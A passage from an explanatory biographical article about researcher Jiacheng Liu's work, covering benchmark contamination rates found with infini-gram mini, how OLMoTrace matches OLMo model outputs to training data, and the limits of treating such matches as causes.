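| Test | Subject | DCLM-baseline | Lowest in 2025 | Highest in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 28 | 9 | 14 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 34 | 3 | 12 |
| SQuAD | Reading comprehension | 40 | 2 | 33 |
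| GSM8K | School maths problems | Under 1 | 1 | 74 |
| AIME 2024 | Competition maths | 0 | 3 | 40 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday situations | 1 | 0 | Under 1 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Several older tests had high contamination rates, while most programming tests had almost no contamination. CommonsenseQA, which Liu had used in his early research, was also nearly uncontaminated. Newer tests tended to appear in the later snapshots. For example, AIME 2024 was absent from the older collections, but 12 of its 30 problems appeared in two of the 2025 snapshots. Some of the test items found were on websites that the test makers had used as sources, and others were in papers and blog posts that quoted them as examples.

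The researchers then had a language model sort the dirty items from three of the collections. In DCLM-baseline, 83% appeared with the correct answer in the same form as in the test, and 11% appeared without it. In the January 2025 snapshot, the figures were 58% and 30%. Between 1% and 3% were false positives, usually very short questions such as "Where do you buy vegetables?"

The highest figure, 74.2% for GSM8K, comes from a single snapshot, and the rate was below 8% in the other five. Liu writes in his dissertation that most of the GSM8K matches come from a dataset that tests whether models can spot errors. It reuses the questions with deliberate mistakes in the solutions and does not include the correct answers. His example is from the January snapshot. The researchers did not classify the matches in the snapshot with the 74.2% rate, so it is unclear how many of those questions appeared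 with a correct answer.

The 40% for SQuAD refers to the passages, which come from Wikipedia, so the questions about them may not have been in the searched text. In other cases the study probably missed contamination, because a search for exact strings can't find a reworded question.

Xu and colleagues concluded that contamination could make models seem more capable than they are. This is plausible, especially for tests with high contamination rates in DCLM-baseline, which was prepared for training models. But they did not compare models' scores on clean and contaminated items, so they did not estimate how much contamination inflates scores. They set up a public bulletin to track contamination in new snapshots, and other researchers can submit tests to it for checking.

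### Recognition and later use

*Infini-gram mini* won a Best Paper Award at EMNLP 2025, a leading conference on language processing, held in Suzhou, China, that November. By October 2025, the original infini-gram had answered more than 800 million queries from other people's programs, according to Liu. The traffic repeatedly crashed the server until he moved the service to a machine with more memory. A standard textbook by Jurafsky and Martin mentions infini-gram as a modern version of the n-gram model, and course notes from Northeastern University use it as an example in a lesson on the FM-index.

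Researchers at the University of Graz in Austria used infini-gram mini to build a searchable archive of 1.36 billion news articles that Common Crawl had collected since August 2016 (Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev, 2026, *Infini-News*). They wanted a free alternative to commercial archives, which are expensive and restrict how researchers share data. A typical search of the whole collection took about 6.5 milliseconds, much faster than in Xu's tests, but recently used parts of the index were already in memory. In the University of Graz's *A queryable corpus of (almost) all the news in the world*, one of the builders explains that the first search after the system has been idle takes a few seconds. The public version was running on a Raspberry Pi, a small and cheap computer, with an external hard drive.

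## Tracing model outputs at Ai2, the doctorate and after, 2024 to 2026

Infini-gram can search trillions of tokens, but the user has to decide what to search for, and a reader of a chatbot's answer may not know which phrases are worth checking. Tracing the answer to its training data also requires an index of the text the chatbot learned from, which most AI companies keep secret. Liu was able to work on both problems as a student researcher at Ai2, a research institute in Seattle, during his doctorate.

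Ai2's OLMo language models are fully open: the institute publishes their training data, weights, training recipe and code. Other developers often release only the weights, or let people use a model through a website without releasing any of it. In his dissertation, Liu points out that the public can inspect the training data only when a model is fully open. A company with a closed model could still use its own data to trace the model's outputs privately.

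At Ai2, Liu led the development of OLMoTrace, which finds passages in an OLMo model's answer that also occur in its training data. Taylor Blanton was the lead engineer. *OLMoTrace* (2025) lists Liu and Blanton as the core contributors among its 31 authors, who also include designers, engineers and project managers. Hannaneh Hajishirzi, Noah Smith and Jesse Dodge mentored Liu's projects at the institute.

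OLMoTrace is part of the Ai2 Playground, a public website where people can chat with the institute's models. When a user turns it on, it highlights matching phrases in the answer and lists the documents that contain them. Clicking a phrase narrows the list to the documents containing it.

### How OLMoTrace works

The largest model OLMoTrace supported at launch was OLMo-2-32B-Instruct. Its training data has 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. Nearly all of this is pretraining data, but the index also covers the smaller datasets that Ai2 used later to improve the model and teach it to follow instructions.

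OLMoTrace first finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training data. A stretch can't start or end in the middle of a word, and it can't continue past a full stop or a line break. The program also ignores any stretch that is part of a longer match.

Looking up every possible stretch would take too long. An answer of 458 tokens, the average in the team's tests, contains 105,111 stretches (458 × 459 ÷ 2). Liu developed an algorithm that needs only about 500 lookups, roughly one for each token where a stretch could start.

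The algorithm uses a suffix array, which is sorted alphabetically. For each starting point in the answer, it searches for all the text from there to the end. The training data will rarely contain such a long passage, but the search still ends where the passage would belong in the array. Because the array is sorted, the longest match must be at the beginning of one of the two entries next to that place. The algorithm compares both entries with the answer and keeps the longer match.

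For example, suppose the training data is again the string "aabaca" and the model's answer is "abab". The sorted suffixes are "a", "aabaca", "abaca", "aca", "baca" and "ca".

| Starting letter of the answer | Search for | Where the search ends | Longest match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | abab | Between "aabaca" and "abaca" | aba | Keep |
| 2nd | bab | Between "aca" and "baca" | ba | Drop, because it is inside "aba" |
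| 3rd | ab | At "abaca", which begins with it | ab | Keep |
| 4th | b | At "baca", which begins with it | b | Drop, because it is inside "ab" |

This takes four searches, while checking every stretch of "abab" separately would take ten. The saving grows with the length of the answer.

The searches don't depend on each other, so the program can run many of them at the same time. Disk speed is the main limit. The team split the index into 12 parts, and searching each part takes about 40 steps with two disk reads per step, so each token in the answer needs about 960 reads across all the parts. The disks can handle 80,000 reads a second, so a 100-token answer takes about 1.2 seconds. Liu's earlier trick of requesting data before the search needed it had made infini-gram faster, but it slowed OLMoTrace because the disks were already busy, so the team turned it off.

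Many of the matches are just common phrases. To find the more interesting ones, OLMoTrace gives each stretch a score based on how often its tokens occur in the training data:

score = P(first token) × P(second token) × … × P(last token)

P is a token's share of all the tokens in the training data. A stretch scores lower if it is longer or contains rarer tokens. OLMoTrace keeps the lowest-scoring stretches, one for every 20 tokens in the answer, or 23 for an answer of average length. In a test on 98 conversations from Ai2's internal use of the models, the stretches it kept averaged 10.4 tokens.

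The program then fetches up to ten documents for each stretch, choosing at random if there are more. It merges overlapping stretches into a single highlight and combines excerpts from the same document. Finally, it ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that gives higher scores to documents that share words with a query, especially uncommon words. The query is the user's question plus the model's answer. Brighter colours mark the documents and phrases with higher scores. Users see 80 tokens of text around each match and can open a longer excerpt, often with a link to the original web page.

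Finding the stretches and fetching the documents for an answer took 4.46 seconds on average. Earlier methods of tracing a model's behaviour needed too much computing power to work with trillions of tokens.

### Are the documents relevant?

A ten-token match can come from a document on a different subject. To find out how often this happened, the team asked an expert to rate the first five documents for each of the 98 conversations from 0 (about something else) to 3 (a close match to what the user probably wanted to know). The team then had GPT-4o rate the documents on the same scale and used its scores to choose better settings. The last column counts a document as relevant if it scored 2 or 3.

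| Settings | Judge | Average score, first document | Average score, first five | Relevant among first five (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Human expert | 1.90 | 1.43 | 46.2 |
| Early | GPT-4o | 1.73 | 1.28 | 47.0 |
| Final | GPT-4o | 1.82 | 1.50 | 55.1 |

The new settings mainly improved the relevance of documents further down the list. One change, selecting stretches by the score based on rare tokens instead of by length, raised the share of relevant documents in first place from 57% to 64%.

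Nearly half of the first five documents were still too general or off topic. The final figures also depend on GPT-4o's judgment, since no human rated the results with the final settings. Its scores correlated with the expert's at 0.73, which is fairly good, but the team had chosen the model and its prompt to match that one expert's ratings.

About 97% of the documents that OLMoTrace found were pretraining data. Another 2.4% came from post-training, the last stage, in which developers teach a model how to answer. Post-training data made up only about 0.05% of all the documents it searched, so the models' answers seem to share far more wording with that data than its small share would suggest. Liu notes in his dissertation that the proportions depend heavily on the subject of the conversation.

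### A competition maths problem

One of the paper's examples is OLMo's correct answer to a problem from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. In the problem, a player picks four different numbers from 1 to 10, and the lottery then draws four. Matching at least two wins a prize, and matching all four wins the grand prize. The task is to find the probability that a player who has won a prize has won the grand prize.

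OLMoTrace highlighted this step in the answer:

10! ÷ (4! × (10 − 4)!) = 210

This is the number of ways to draw four numbers from ten. The same calculation, in the same notation, appeared in the model's post-training data. Liu and colleagues give this as an example of how the tool can help people understand how models learned to do arithmetic and solve maths problems.

The match is good evidence that OLMo had seen this calculation before, so it may not have worked out the 210 itself. But that calculation is routine. The harder part is counting the draws that win a prize. Of these, 90 match exactly two numbers, 24 match three and one matches all four, making 115. Only one of them wins the grand prize, so the probability is 1/115. The total of 210 isn't needed, because it cancels out. The example doesn't show how OLMo knew which draws to count or how to combine the numbers.

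### A match is not a cause

The paper's title describes OLMoTrace as tracing outputs "back to" training data, and Liu writes in his dissertation that it often reveals where models learn certain facts. But a word-for-word match proves only that the text was in the training data, not that the model wrote the phrase because of it.

Liu and colleagues are more careful in the paper's limitations section, where they write that the documents "should not be interpreted as having a causal effect on the LM output" and are not supporting evidence or citations for it. Elsewhere, they say they rely on a rule of thumb that training examples with the same wording are likely to have influenced the answer. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

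In another of their examples, OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien that included the phrase "I'm going on an adventure", and OLMoTrace found the phrase in a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. The phrase is a well-known line from the first *Hobbit* film, so many other documents probably contain it, and removing the fan fiction from the training data might have made no difference to the story. A long, unusual phrase that occurs in only one document would be much stronger evidence of a connection.

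A model may also learn a fact from a document that expresses it in different words, and OLMoTrace will not find that document. An answer with few highlights could therefore still depend heavily on the training data.

Influence functions, an older method, come closer to measuring cause because they use the model's gradients to estimate how much each training example affected a particular output. Liu and colleagues say the method requires too much computation for trillions of tokens.

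Liu and colleagues also suggest using OLMoTrace to check facts, which has a similar problem. In their example, OLMo writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and the user can open a web page in the training data that contains the same words. But the training data also contains false statements, and a popular misconception would probably have many matches. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the user still has to judge whether the page is reliable.

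The documents can also look more like sources than they are because some chatbots search the web and base their answers on the pages they find. OLMoTrace searches only after the model has finished its answer, so the search doesn't affect what the model writes.

### Use by other researchers

OLMoTrace won the Best Demo Award at ACL 2025, a major conference on language processing. By October 2025, more than 5,000 people had used it, according to Liu.

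Researchers have also applied the approach to questions its developers did not study. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), a study of how models' moral reasoning varies between languages, looked for matches between answers from the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and its training data. The researchers used infini-gram's public search service instead of the Playground. They found little word-for-word overlap in any language, and most of it was in the reasoning that led up to a judgment rather than the judgment itself.

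This is useful evidence that the model was not simply copying moral judgments. The researchers also suggested that it draws on its training data differently depending on the language. Exact matches can't settle that, since the model could have learned the same moral view from text with different wording or in another language.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into the inner workings of AI models, concludes that word-for-word matching works very well for memorised facts. It is less useful for translation, poetry and reasoning, where a model may combine several sources in ways the matches do not explain. The lottery problem is a good example of this weakness.

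OLMoTrace can also make copyrighted text, personal information and offensive material in the training data easier to find. Liu and colleagues list this as a risk, though the data was already public.

### Other work on language models

Liu also worked on the OLMo models themselves and co-wrote the OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 reports with many others. He and Akshita Bhagia were joint first authors of *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), which used small models to predict larger models' results on eight tests. By Liu's account, the predictions were within 2% for models with up to 13 billion parameters and took less than 1% of the computing power needed for pretraining. Such predictions could help developers avoid spending money on a disappointing large model.

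*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), led by Hamish Ivison, compared two ways of training a model on judgments about which of two answers is better. In PPO, developers train a separate model to score answers, then use reinforcement learning to raise the main model's scores. In DPO, they train the main model directly on the judgments, without a scoring model. Liu also co-wrote *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (2025), which measured the creativity of language models by comparing their writing with text from the web.

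### The dissertation and after

Liu's 2025 dissertation brings together infini-gram, OLMoTrace and infini-gram mini. Yejin Choi and Hajishirzi chaired the committee, and the other members were Luke Zettlemoyer, who had worked on infini-gram, and Shane Steinert-Threlkeld.

In the conclusion, Liu argues that making a system much larger can be a research contribution in itself, because each big increase in size brings unexpected problems. The infini-gram indexes grew until they exceeded the 128 tebibytes (about 141 terabytes) of address space that Linux allows a program, so he had to change how the software read its files, which made it slightly slower. OLMoTrace ran into a limit on the number of threads, or parallel strands of work, that a program can start, so it has to process answers in chunks instead of all at once.

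He also proposes future research, including extending the search engines to find approximate matches, such as phrases with a few words added, removed or replaced. Another proposal is to support regular expressions, which describe a pattern of text instead of a fixed phrase. Approximate matching would help OLMoTrace find lightly edited copies, though probably not a fact explained in completely different words.

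A third proposal would connect his work on training data with his work on predicting test scores. Existing prediction methods, including his own with Bhagia, do not account for the content or quality of the training data. Liu suspects that a model's ability at a task depends on the share of its training data relevant to the skill involved. If so, a smaller collection with more of the right examples could produce a better model than a larger general one. He presents this as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

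Near the end of his doctorate, Liu spent a few months at Stanford University, where Choi had moved by then, and at the chip company NVIDIA. He does not describe his projects there, but he writes that he had become interested in using language models to synthesise molecules and discover drugs. He thanks several people for that period, including Arash Vahdat, the chemist Alán Aspuru-Guzik and Aspuru-Guzik's team at the University of Toronto. Liu also co-authored a paper in the journal *PNAS* about detecting new virus variants from only a few examples.

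H2Lab, Hajishirzi's research group at the University of Washington, has announced that Liu defended his dissertation. Stanford Data Science's page on Liu still listed him as a PhD candidate in May 2026, but it is probably out of date. His profile on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, lists no employer, and no reliable public source names a position he has held since finishing his doctorate.
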